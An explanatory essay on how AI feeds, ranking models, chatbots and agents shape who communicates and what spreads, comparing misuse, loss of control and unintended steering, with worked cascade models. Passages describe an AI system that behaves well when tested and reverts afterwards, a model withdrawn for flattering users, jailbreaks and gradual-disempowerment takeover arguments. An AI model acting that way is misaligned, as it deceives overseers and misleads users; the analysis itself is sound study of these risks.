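# AI systems as intermediaries in human communication, and who controls whom people talk to and what spreads

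## How AI systems come between people who communicate

A mediating system is an AI system that stands between people who communicate and affects which messages or contacts reach them, or in what form. A social network's feed is a familiar example. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and two years later began suggesting new contacts under the heading "People You May Know". Spam filters were sorting email even earlier. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots became mediating systems too, and by 2026 the same kind of software was writing people's messages and summarizing the ones they received.

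Any single intervention of this sort is small, such as moving a post up three places or showing a stranger's name at the side of the screen. But the same few programs do this for billions of people every day, which raises the question of how much of a society's conversation they could end up arranging, and on whose behalf. Steering is any systematic effect of a mediating system on who communicates or what spreads, intended or not. It can be misuse, where a person or organisation gains while the people steered lose out, or it can follow from a loss of control, where nobody responsible could notice and correct the system without unacceptable expense or harm. The effect that matters most here is on political coordination, in which people act together on a public matter, from a protest to a treaty, and each will act only if enough others do.

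### People and channels as a network

A network represents each person as a point, called a node, and each channel between two people as a line, called a link. Links can run one way; for example, a million people may follow a footballer who follows none of them.

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a town of 10,000 has about 50 million. If everyone has 200 contacts in the town, only a million of those pairs, or 2%, are in touch, and it matters a great deal which pairs they are.

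A mediating system can change two things in this drawing. The first is which links exist. Link recommendation, software that suggests new contacts or accounts to follow, can add links directly. If the east and west halves of the town share no links, news from the east will never reach the west, however interesting it is, until somebody accepts a suggestion that joins the two.

AI systems can also affect which messages pass along existing links. Let p be the chance that a recipient sees a given message. If p is 0.1, someone with 1,000 followers reaches 100 of them on average. Lowering p to 0.02 cuts that audience to 20 without changing the follower count on the profile page. Neither the writer nor the 80 lost readers could easily tell.

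The drawing leaves out what people know about each other. Ten thousand residents might each read about a public meeting in a personal feed without knowing whether their neighbours saw it too. A notice on the town hall door creates common knowledge far more readily than separate feeds do. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on.

### One message, from sender to reader

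Suppose a nurse, Amina, learns that the council plans to close a clinic and wants her neighbours to come to a meeting on Thursday, including Ben, who lives three streets away. AI can act on a message from Amina to Ben at seven points, although few messages would go through all seven.

The first comes before Amina has written anything, when software can affect whether Ben follows her. If it never shows him her account, he probably never follows it. X, formerly Twitter, lists "who to follow" among the sources that supply its "For You" feed, in the notes it publishes with the feed's code.

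AI systems can also draft messages. OpenAI sells personal agents called "dots" that can draft emails and work through Gmail and the office chat service Slack, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Amina asks for an invitation and receives a draft, which she may or may not change. Some of her neighbours read Portuguese more easily than English, so translation is a third point at which an AI system can come between them. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, has offered to translate messages inside a chat since September 2025, but the readers who need a translation are the least able to check it.

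Moderation means removing or holding back messages that break a rule or look like spam. X's notes describe filtering posts as well as retrieving and ranking them. They also mention "brand safety" signals among the data attached to each post. Brand safety is an advertising term that concerns material companies do not want next to their advertisements.

Next comes ranking, the choice and ordering of the items a person sees in a feed, an inbox or search results. X gathers posts from accounts that Ben follows and adds others from accounts that he does not. A single model then orders the two piles together. X adapted that model from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released openly, but its job here is to predict what Ben will do with each post. The score is a weighted sum of those predictions, along these lines:

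score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of each action and w is the weight the company gives it. Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher, even if the posts stay the same. Suppose Ben would like Amina's notice with probability 0.05 and reply to it with probability 0.01, while for a quarrel about parking the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.06. With a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on replies, the notice scores 0.15 and the quarrel 0.63. If the weight on replies is zero, the notice scores higher, 0.05 to 0.03.

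Most platforms train their ranking systems to increase engagement, which they define as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. They could pursue other goals instead. Bridging ranking, for example, favours items that people on different sides of a divide value.

Ben may also never see the post. He might search for the clinic on Google and read the AI-written answer above the links. Tech Policy Press' *How AI driven search may reshape democracy economics and human agency* reports a concern in preliminary studies that such answers give Google more control over what people see and make it harder to check and compare sources. This loss hasn't been measured, but a summary has room for only a few facts and may leave out the date of the meeting. Dots filter private information in a similar way. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes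 how they watch connected email and calendars and flag changes that the user may have missed. This means they also leave out other information.

At the seventh point, an agent replies for the reader. Apple's and Google's phones already do a simple version of this, answering unknown callers with an automated voice that asks who is calling and why. OpenAI plans to go further. It says that dots will soon have their own email addresses, manage schedules over email threads and answer questions in meetings, though these functions were still promises in December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists, among other uses, spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping the organiser rearrange the shifts, which is almost exactly Amina's situation. If Ben had an agent too, the two programs could settle who comes on Thursday without either person reading the exchange.

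### How much communication passes through

AI systems come between people mostly through ranked feeds. Meta (2026) reported that 3.64 billion people, more than two in five people alive, used at least one of its apps on an average day in September 2026, 3% more than a year before. This figure overstates the reach of Meta's ranked feeds because it covers WhatsApp and Messenger as well as Facebook and Instagram, so it includes people who only send messages on WhatsApp.

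In November 2025, US judge James Boasberg found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends, as SpaceDaily reported. The figures describe January 2025, according to Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media*. Boasberg was ruling against the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator that had sued Meta as a monopolist in "personal social networking". Meta had a strong incentive to press these figures because it was arguing that its apps compete with TikTok and YouTube, but Boasberg accepted them after weighing them against the regulator's case.

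This changes the network drawing quite a lot. Users of these apps once saw mostly what reached them through links they had made themselves. Now the software links a viewer to an account the viewer has never heard of. The link lasts for one video, and then the software makes another, so link recommendation and ranking have more or less merged.

The standard source on news use is the Digital News Report, a yearly international survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports from its latest edition that 69% of respondents use YouTube for some purpose and 67% use Facebook. Chatbots are a much less common source of news. The share of respondents who get news from one in a given week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but it did not rise in Britain or the United States.

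Far more people use the assistants for some purpose. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to figures compiled in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In December it still reported more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying. These are the company's own counts, and much of the use, such as homework, recipes and code, doesn't involve communicating with another person.

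Agents that act for their users are newer and much rarer. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in August 2026. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within about two months, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That is about 2.5 million people a day, fewer than one for every thousand who open a Meta app.

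However, how much people use a system is a poor guide to its influence. Press Gazette reports that Facebook has returned to growth as a source of news after Meta changed its algorithm in 2025 to make publishers' posts more prominent. The change may have altered what a large public reads, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the effects of everything else that happened that year. A randomised experiment can, because researchers assign people at random to, for example, the old feed or the new one, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

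Such experiments usually report their results in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. For example, affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. If that gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, a feed that widens it by 0.1 standard deviations widens it by two points.

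### Who runs these systems, and what goes round them

Facebook and Instagram belong to Meta, YouTube belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and TikTok grew under the ownership of the Chinese company ByteDance. Judge Boasberg held that Meta has no monopoly because these services compete for users' time. But Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that two other federal judges had already found that Google illegally monopolised online search and advertising markets.

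The Meta ruling settles less about who controls online communication than it might seem to. The question under competition law is whether rivals keep a company in check. That is separate from how many companies control the platforms and whether they run them differently. Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram WhatsApp deals* reprints Boasberg's finding that the four platforms now have "nearly identical main features". A user who is tired of one platform's ranked feed of short videos can switch to another platform, but the feed there is likely to be similar.

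Control within these companies is sometimes concentrated even further. On the day it reported its September figures, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which one analyst quoted by KSAT saw as a way to pay for AI without diluting Zuckerberg's control. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released its ranking code on 20 January 2026 and that Musk promised a new release with notes every four weeks. Outsiders can now see which quantities go into the ranking score, but its effect on a particular person's feed also depends on data about that person, which only X holds.

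*From search engines to AI agents* (Ortiz-Freuler and Castells, 2026) describes three interfaces through which communication power now operates worldwide: search engines, social media and AI agents. Companies such as Google, Facebook, TikTok and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek use the design of these interfaces to consolidate their authority. States try either to use the interfaces for national goals or to end the companies' control of them. The companies comply or resist, depending on which will keep a market open to them.

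Because this framework is conceptual, it cannot be used to measure how much power each side has, but it is useful for showing that firms and the public are not the only sides. The state's role is clearest in China, which blocks Facebook, YouTube and X. Domestic services such as Tencent's WeChat and ByteDance's Douyin serve similar purposes there and operate under Chinese law.

A fair amount of communication still bypasses these AI systems. People talk at work and at home, call and text each other, listen to the radio and pin up notices. Nobody publishes a daily total for any of it. WhatsApp shows private chats in chronological order, and end-to-end encryption keeps Meta from reading them in transit.

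Yet private messaging does not fully bypass AI systems. Boasberg observed that people now tend to scroll through AI-recommended content and privately message what they like to a friend. Software has therefore selected the content of these messages, even though it doesn't rank them. Meta has also put its assistant inside WhatsApp, which Zuckerberg calls the leading place where people use Meta AI, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*.

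Agents would reach further into people's private information, since they are of little use without access to a person's mail and calendar. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that agents controlled by the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce, or by the firms trying to unseat them, would probably increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave, and strengthen incumbents. They would prefer "agent advocates", which answer to the user.

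Their argument is about where incentives lead, and they made it before there was much evidence to test it against. Products now exist for both of the alternatives they described. Meta, an incumbent, has Muse, and OpenAI has dots, which it has switched on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise.

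## The arguments about misuse, loss of control and unintended steering

Warnings about AI in public conversation often conflate misuse, loss of control and unintended steering. In unintended steering, one AI system or a collection of them changes who hears what, although nobody chose that result.

Misuse, loss of control and unintended steering need different remedies. Changing who owns a system won't fix steering that no owner ordered, and a reliable off switch doesn't help much if the person who controls it is the one misusing the system.

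| | Whose aim does the steering serve? | Who can notice it? | Who can stop it, and at what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The person or organisation that ordered it | Those who gave the order, but often not the people steered | Whoever gave the order, cheaply; everyone else only through law, pressure or leaving |
| Loss of control | An aim the system acquired in training and its operators do not share | Perhaps nobody, or the operators when it is too late | Nobody, at a bearable cost |
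| Unintended steering | Nobody's, though some people may profit | Someone who compares many users or several systems | Each owner can change its own part; changing the whole may take an agreement |

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use a similar division from earlier work on AI governance into misuse, accidents, and structural risks, which arise from the way a technology changes its surroundings. Accidents include more than loss of control. If a faulty filter hides every post containing the word "clinic" and an engineer soon repairs it, that is an accident, but the company never lost control.

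Whether a case counts as misuse, loss of control or unintended steering can change while the software stays the same. If a company discovers that its ranking happens to bury a movement's posts and leaves it alone because that is convenient, the unintended steering has become misuse. The word "bearable" also needs care. A repair that costs 1% of revenue may look unbearable to a company's managers, but if they decline to pay for it, they have made a choice, not lost control.

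### A movement that loses a third of its audience

Suppose Amina's campaign for one clinic has grown into a national movement. Its posts on one social network reach 300,000 people a week in March and 200,000 a week in April, and its organisers suspect censorship.

They should first find out whether the missing 100,000 people were followers. Say the movement has a million followers, each of whom sees its posts in a given week with probability 0.2, and the network also shows the posts to 100,000 people who don't follow it. If the posts no longer reach those 100,000, the change is in recommendations to strangers. If the probability for followers has dropped to 0.1, something is holding posts back from people who asked for them. In either case, the cause may be that readers are bored. The company can check by showing the posts to a random sample of the old audience. If these people respond as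 often as they did in March, boredom isn't the cause.

If football clubs, bakeries and the movement's opponents also lost a third of their audience that week, the network probably changed something for everyone, for instance by favouring video. A loss confined to the movement still doesn't prove that anyone intended it, because its posts may share some trait, such as long paragraphs, that a new ranking model scores lower. Researchers can narrow down the cause by using new accounts to publish pairs of posts that differ only in whether they name the movement, then comparing their average reach.

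Misuse usually leaves a record of an order, such as a list of accounts whose scores the software multiplies by 0.5, an entry in the change log, or a message from a ministry or an advertiser. Engineers can test the rule's effect by removing it for a random half of users and checking whether the audience returns in that half. A careful censor would ask for less "local grievance content" rather than name the movement, so an auditor needs the correspondence as well as the code.

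In a case of loss of control, there is no such order, and the engineers want the audience back. The history of repairs reveals the problem. Engineers correct the ranking, the loss of audience returns in another form after the next round of training, and only taking down the whole feed works. One failed repair is weak evidence, since ordinary bugs often survive the first attempt to fix them. A system that behaved well whenever engineers tested it and reverted afterwards would be far stronger evidence.

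Unintended steering may leave no record that looks wrong. Imagine that each post has to get past four systems belonging to different companies: a spam filter, a ranking model, an assistant that summarises the feed, and another that decides which notifications deserve attention. Each lets through 90% of the audience, independently of the others. The share that remains is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

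so a third of the audience has gone although no operator sees a loss of more than a tenth. A company that repairs its own part completely raises the share only to 0.73. To establish the cause, researchers would have to switch the four systems on and off in different combinations for randomly chosen users, and four companies would have to let them.

The organisers can make the comparisons and post the pairs themselves, but nearly everything else they would need is in company records. They may well be able to show that the movement lost more than its share without ever being able to show why.

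### Weak persuasion and lost invitations

Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) is an early argument mostly about misuse, although its title suggests loss of control. Kokotajlo speculated about software that takes a conclusion and an audience and produces the arguments most likely to convince that audience. The argument is roughly that these tools would improve, and people would use them to persuade outsiders and to keep themselves and their fellow believers from doubting. Defences would improve too, but not quite enough to keep up. Argument would then settle fewer disagreements, and the ideologies whose supporters run the technology platforms would gain an advantage.

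His own forecast was milder than this suggests. He expected slow, gradual progress and a deterioration in how societies reason together, "but not a massive one". The post's subtitle is a question about an "AI takeover without AGI or agency". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. When a reader questioned whether the post described an AI takeover, he agreed that the phrase had been a mistake.

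By the three questions, most of his scenario counts as misuse, because whoever supplies the message chooses the aim. The believers who use a tool on themselves are a stranger case, because they choose the aim at the start but become steadily less able to notice if it was a bad one.

Persuasion may not work well enough for any of this. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in the era of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, collects the reasons for doubt. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Where studies of propaganda found measurable effects, these were small, about one or two percentage points of the vote. Tricks that easily persuade people should also be rare, because evolution would have selected against people whom any stranger could talk into anything.

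The essay replies that persuaders have always been short of time. A campaigner gets only minutes with a voter, but an AI companion or assistant could get years with a user, as a spouse does. Practice would also be cheap, since at $20 an hour, $100 million pays for about 30 million ten-minute conversations from which a system could learn. The essay gives a 30% chance that such companions become technically possible at least a year before AI that can plan over long periods, and the same chance for assistants that people trust to filter their news, but it calls these "very made-up numbers". It rates the whole danger at about a tenth of that from more standard failures of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

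Later evidence has weakened this doubt somewhat. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites studies suggesting that AI systems can be more persuasive than people. But its main point is about how AI may affect the way people describe problems. Research on the press has long found that media change opinions only modestly and have more influence on which issues people think about (agenda-setting) and how they describe them (framing). If millions of people draft and summarise with a few similarly trained models, fewer ways of describing a problem may circulate, even if nobody's opinion changes.

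Controlling who sees a message can disrupt political coordination without persuading anyone. Amina's neighbours already want the clinic open. If each will come to the meeting only if enough others will, then making them less likely to see the invitation can keep everyone away without changing anyone's opinion. The claim that persuasion is weak is a good objection to Kokotajlo's scenario, but it does little to answer the fear that somebody controls which messages reach people.

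### When nobody is doing the persuading

Persuasion needs a persuader. The argument about "gradual disempowerment" does not. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, credit the idea to Kulveit and colleagues (2025), and it runs in five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, buy and complain, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
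2. AI takes over more and more of that work and thought.
3. Both kinds of influence then weaken. The second can disappear without anyone repealing a law or rigging a vote.
4. Where a system rewards something that people don't want, AI pursues the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one domain speed up losses in the others, because economic power shapes what people read and both shape politics.

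By the end of this process, people would have too little influence to reverse it. The argument bears on communication when applied to culture. Until recently a joke, a slogan or a sermon needed a human author and spread only if people thought it worth repeating. Software now writes some posts, ranks them and condenses them for readers, so an idea could in principle spread mainly because software tends to produce it, rank it highly or keep it in summaries.

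Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare AI to oil revenue. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens, because they need less from them. AI could likewise reduce a government's need for clerks, soldiers and workers, and weaken citizens' influence over it in several areas at once. The pattern is well documented among oil states, but its extension to AI is a forecast, and a government that no longer needs many clerks may still need votes.

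Offline ties count against the cultural version of the argument, because people get many of their values from family, friends and colleagues. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that fears about filter bubbles, in which algorithms show people only what they agree with, have been exaggerated. They cite studies that found people are less segregated by ideology online than in their face-to-face circles. This should lower confidence that feeds can remake a culture within a few years.

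But offline ties probably protect what people believe better than they protect people's ability to act on it together. They pass on convictions well and are much worse at gathering 10,000 strangers within days. Software also influences offline conversations, since friends often talk about what a feed chose for them, a habit that Judge Boasberg noticed among Meta's users.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. They list four requirements for control, which can help clarify what it would mean for a society to control the ideas it lives by.

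People must be able to set goals and revise them. At the scale of humanity, they do this by arguing, persuading and imitating one another, without a central body directing them. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and a feed that filters what voters see damages the sensing. They need enough capacity to respond to the range of problems they face, which engineers call requisite variety, and they lack it when software produces claims faster than anyone can check them. Finally, the parts of the system must work toward the same goals, which they don't when readers want to be informed but engineers train the ranking model to attract replies.

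On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A company may fully control its feed while its readers lose control of what they know, so it is always necessary to specify who is in control, and of what. This notion is much wider than that of a system its operators cannot correct, and it may be too wide. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time, and a town with a single partisan newspaper would presumably qualify. They also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it "reliably". The framework is therefore better for identifying which part of a public's control has failed than for measuring whether AI has made matters worse.

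The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only disturb a political system or a public debate, not control it. Chin and colleagues answer that the dispute is largely about framing. In their sense, someone is in control if they watch how a debate works, change its conditions without giving orders, and reliably get the intended result. This seems right, but it is uncomfortable that the description fits a patient censor as well as a healthy public.

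### Well-behaved systems that cause trouble together

Suppose 4,000 residents each ask an AI assistant to write to the council about the clinic. Every letter is polite, different from the others and sincerely meant. At five minutes a letter, one full-time clerk needs more than eight weeks to read them all. The council also can't tell how much residents care from the length and care of their letters, because the assistant wrote them.

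Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give examples like this to show that some failures have nothing to do with how well a model is aligned. Checking identities wouldn't help, because the residents are real. The council could require complicated forms, which would favour people who are good at filling them in, or it could have AI sort the letters, which would add another intermediary between the residents and the people they are writing to. Rebuttals have a similar problem. If a plausible claim is much easier to make than to check, the truth may come out and still not become common knowledge in time for people to act on it.

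They blame other failures on how companies now practise alignment. Assistants trained on what users like tend to agree with them, and training for safe, acceptable answers narrows the range of ideas the models express. Better training could help with these problems, but the clerk would still have limited time.

Societies may adapt, as they adapted to the printing press. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that societies may now have years instead of decades to do so, and that concentrated wealth from AI could weaken the institutions that would have to adapt. That is possible, but they also give evidence that at least one government could still notice a problem and act on it. In 2024, Taiwan asked 447 randomly selected citizens how to deal with faked celebrity advertisements, then passed a law along the lines the citizens proposed. Such advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

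Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, takes the idea of linked systems furthest. Her first premise is that AI becomes "hyperintelligent", a category that includes "savants", which far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others. Her second is that one or more such systems gains an integrated worldwide presence through leading apps and search engines. Her third is that people become nodes in the system when they both supply information to it and receive information from it, which they can do with just a phone. She concludes that these people are part of a "global brain". She thinks the premises about savants and nodes are already true, and that the one about a worldwide system is hard to verify now but likely to come true within five to ten years.

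The premise about intelligence is easy to grant because it counts savants as intelligent. Whether anyone calls the resulting network a brain matters less than the control problem she draws from the premise. Services from different companies might organise themselves into a larger system that nobody designed and nobody can see into, and methods for aligning a single model wouldn't align it. If Amina's and Ben's agents come from rival companies and arrange their Thursday meeting, for example, each company can inspect only its own agent's workings.

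Schneider's further claim that such networks evolve goals is speculative, but linked programs can get out of control without goals. In the Flash Crash of 2010, which Chin and colleagues mention, ordinary trading algorithms reacted to one another in a rapid loop and briefly crashed the stock market.

However, companies own these systems and can switch them off or return to earlier versions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count this as a partial success, because the incentive to please users remained. The withdrawal still shows that a company can notice a fault in its system and act on it.

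An off switch works best when the fault is visible, the system has one owner, and people can do without it for a while. None of these conditions holds in the case of the audience that disappears across four companies' products. Governments can also find that stopping a system has worse consequences than they expected. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a dispute in which companies, rather than the government, threatened to switch services off. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the two sides reached an agreement.

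### Systems that obey the wrong person

If engineers solved loss of control completely, every mediating system would do exactly what its operator asked, even if the operator were a censor. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods serve whoever chooses the values. The technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

Developers can control what a model says at three stages. They can filter the text it trains on, which takes enormous resources, but a model cannot report an event it has never read about unless someone supplies the facts later. After this initial training, they can reward the model for preferred answers and for refusals. This is moderately expensive, and determined users can sometimes get around it. The cheapest method is to apply hidden instructions and filters while the model is answering, which an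 operator can change almost immediately. China's internet regulator reportedly already requires companies to prepare thousands of prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them political.

All alignment suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for when it becomes misuse. They call steering misuse only if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor appeal against it. The second condition largely overlaps with the three questions above.

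Ball and Hackemann list an objection to their view, which is that a government that wants to censor AI could simply ban foreign models instead. That is true, but a ban is easier to notice. Someone who meets a blocked page knows that something is missing, but has no sign of it when a fluent answer leaves out the date of a protest.

They don't want alignment research to stop, since unaligned models also do harm. But they record a more radical view, that "jailbreaks", the tricks users use to get a model to break its rules, are a safeguard for freedom, much like the software people use to get round internet censorship. The same tricks also help criminals, and as alignment improves, they stop working for dissidents and criminals alike.

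So measures against loss of control can strengthen misuse, and misuse can take away the public's means of correcting it. Voters can restrain a government by voting it out, but they first have to hear what it did and learn that others object. If the government steers what appears in people's feeds, it also steers which complaints about the steering they see, and each round leaves fewer people able to notice the next. Chin and colleagues point out that several parties can lose control at once. Steering may also harm the government itself, because officials who depend on the channels they have filtered will find it harder to learn what the public thinks.

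State censorship in one country can even lead AI systems built elsewhere to steer their users without their developers intending it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship had shaped the Chinese text they were trained on.

Ball and Hackemann favour competition as one remedy. If one network buries a movement's posts, the movement can go to another, and the prospect of losing users presumably restrains many owners. This is a strong reply when a single company misbehaves, but the organisers must first notice that they are losing their audience. They then have to bring their followers with them, which is a coordination problem because each follower will move only if enough others do.

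The alternatives may also resemble one another. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied about 88% of businesses' access to language models through programming interfaces in late 2025. A state with a large market can make models more alike, because a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere than to maintain separate versions. Open models, which anyone with enough computing power can run and alter, offer an alternative that social media never did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues welcome them but note that a few suppliers still control the hardware, that institutions tend to buy whatever comes with support and a contract, and that even a group of countries with its own model must decide whose values go into it.

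Competition among owners makes it harder for any one of them to silence a movement, but it also makes unintended steering harder to repair, because no single owner could restore the missing third of the audience by itself, as a monopolist could.

### Steering as a factor in other catastrophes

The most serious version of the argument doesn't require AI itself to do anything catastrophic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen consider both existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely or weaken the response to one. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

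One argument is that AI can add to existential risk long before anyone builds AGI. Its premises are that AI already shifts power between states, companies and the public and affects the security of information, and that such changes can worsen known dangers. For instance, rivalry over AI can make it harder for governments to cooperate on anything else.

Poor communication could undermine the response to a pandemic. Suppose health officials need people to stay at home for a fortnight. The plan can fail if the warning reaches some people late, others receive it alongside ten plausible contradictions, and hardly anyone can tell whether their neighbours will comply, even if nobody is persuaded that the virus is harmless. A hostile government could cause this deliberately, but ordinary ranking and summarising could also cause it unintentionally.

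Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about benefits and do not estimate the net effect. That is a serious gap, because the same systems can translate a warning into forty languages within minutes. Their paper shows that present-day AI could lead to catastrophe, but the same is true of most technologies that affect politics, so the size of the effect matters more than its existence.

But even a small effect could matter if the response depends on a threshold. Suppose the fortnight at home works only if at least 70% of people comply. A three-point fall in compliance would then make the measure fail if compliance started at 72%, but would change little if it started at 90%.

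## Mathematical models of spread and of collective action

Communication also has tipping points, like the 70% compliance that the fortnight at home needed, and researchers study them with two kinds of mathematical model. In a model of spread, someone who sees an item passes it on with a certain probability, whatever other people do. In a model of collective action, people decide whether to take part based on how many others are taking part. Spread models can explain why news of Amina's meeting reaches the whole town or hardly anyone, and collective action models can explain why the people it reaches turn up or stay at home.

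Both kinds of model can show that a little steering could change a great deal, but not that it does, because the result depends on numbers the modeller has to assume or measure, such as how many others people need to see taking part before they join in.

### How a post takes off

Let n be the number of contacts a person has, s the share of those contacts who see what this person posts, and p the chance that someone who sees the item passes it on. Each person who shares the item then leads, on average, R others to share it, where

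R = n × s × p

Epidemiologists use the same idea for the number of people each patient infects, which they call the reproduction number.

Suppose Amina and her neighbours have 200 contacts each and p is 0.02. If the network's ranking shows a post to 30% of each sharer's contacts (s = 0.30), 60 people see it and R is 1.2. If the company retrains its ranking model and s falls to 0.20, 40 people see it and R is 0.8. Each round of sharing has, on average, R times as many new sharers as the round before, so the tenth round has about six when R is 1.2 and about 0.1 when R is 0.8.

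These are averages, and many posts die early because the first few viewers happen not to share them. To find the chance that a post takes off, assume that the number of people who reshare it from any one sharer follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution describes counts of independent, fairly rare events, such as 60 viewers who each share with a probability of 2%. Let S be the chance that a share sets off a large cascade, meaning one that would go on forever in an unlimited population. A share fails to do so only if none of the reshares it leads to sets one off. Each reshare succeeds with probability S, so the average number of successful ones is R × S, and the Poisson formula gives e^(−R × S) as the chance that there are none. Therefore

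S = 1 − e^(−R × S)

The solution is about 0.31 when R is 1.2, and the only solution is zero when R is 1 or less. Cutting s from 0.30 to 0.20 therefore reduces the chance of a large cascade from about 31% to zero, although nobody has deleted the post and Amina has as many followers as before. When R is 0.8, an average of five people share a post, including the person who wrote it.

Posting more notices raises the chance that one will take off only if R is above the tipping point. If ten of Amina's friends post separate notices and R is 1.2, the chance that at least one takes off is 98%. If R is 0.8, none of them will take off by itself, although more notices will still reach more people in total.

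The effect of reducing a post's visibility depends on its initial R. A post with an R of 2 has an 80% chance of starting a large cascade, and losing a third of its visibility lowers that chance to 45%. A post with an R of 0.9 would not have started a large cascade even at full visibility. So organisers who learn that a company reduced their reach by a third still don't know how much harm it did.

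The chance that a post takes off also depends on how unequal people's audiences are. Suppose nine people in ten have no followers and the tenth has 2,000. The average is still 200 and R is still 1.2, but a post by a randomly chosen person has only a 3% chance of taking off. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that algorithms designed for a narrow objective can concentrate visibility in a network and marginalise communities already at its edge. In this example, concentration would make it much harder for an ordinary resident to get a post to take off, even if the average post did as well as before.

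### When recommendations and opinions change each other

The formula for R assumes a fixed network, but link recommendation changes the network. People's contacts influence their opinions, and their opinions can influence which contacts the software suggests next. Holme and Newman modelled a loop between opinions and links in 2006. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) models one in which software recommends links, favouring people who already have contacts in common.

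Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, let the software also favour people with similar opinions. An opinion in their model is a number whose sign shows which side a person is on and whose size shows how strongly. Each round has three steps:

1. Everyone in turn receives one suggested contact and accepts it.
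2. Each person then drops an old contact at random, because attention is limited.
3. Everyone's opinion fades slightly towards neutral and moves in the direction of their contacts' average influence. Extreme contacts have more influence than moderate ones, but only up to a limit.

One setting, η, controls how much weight the software gives to shared contacts when it suggests people. If one candidate has eight contacts in common with Ben and another has one, the software is about 8^η times as likely to suggest the first. That is roughly three times when η is 0.5, eight times when it is 1, and 512 times when it is 3. A similar setting controls the weight given to similar opinions.

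If suggestions are random, the whole population drifts to the same extreme. Once suggestions are biased strongly enough, the population splits instead. Suggestions based mainly on opinion split it at roughly η = 1 into two groups of about equal size with no links between them. Suggestions based mainly on shared contacts split it only at higher values of η, leaving a large majority and many small, isolated communities.

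Dantas Franco and colleagues found a better result in between. When the software gave somewhat more than half the weight to matching opinions and also weakly favoured shared contacts, the two sides stayed connected and their opinions became less extreme. The surviving links matter for spread as well as for polarisation, because a notice cannot cross a network that has split in two.

Dantas Franco and colleagues chose an opinion rule under which any connected network with fixed or random links ends in agreement, so only the recommendations can cause a split in their model. Because it leaves out every other cause, the model can't be used to estimate how much of the division in a real society comes from recommendations.

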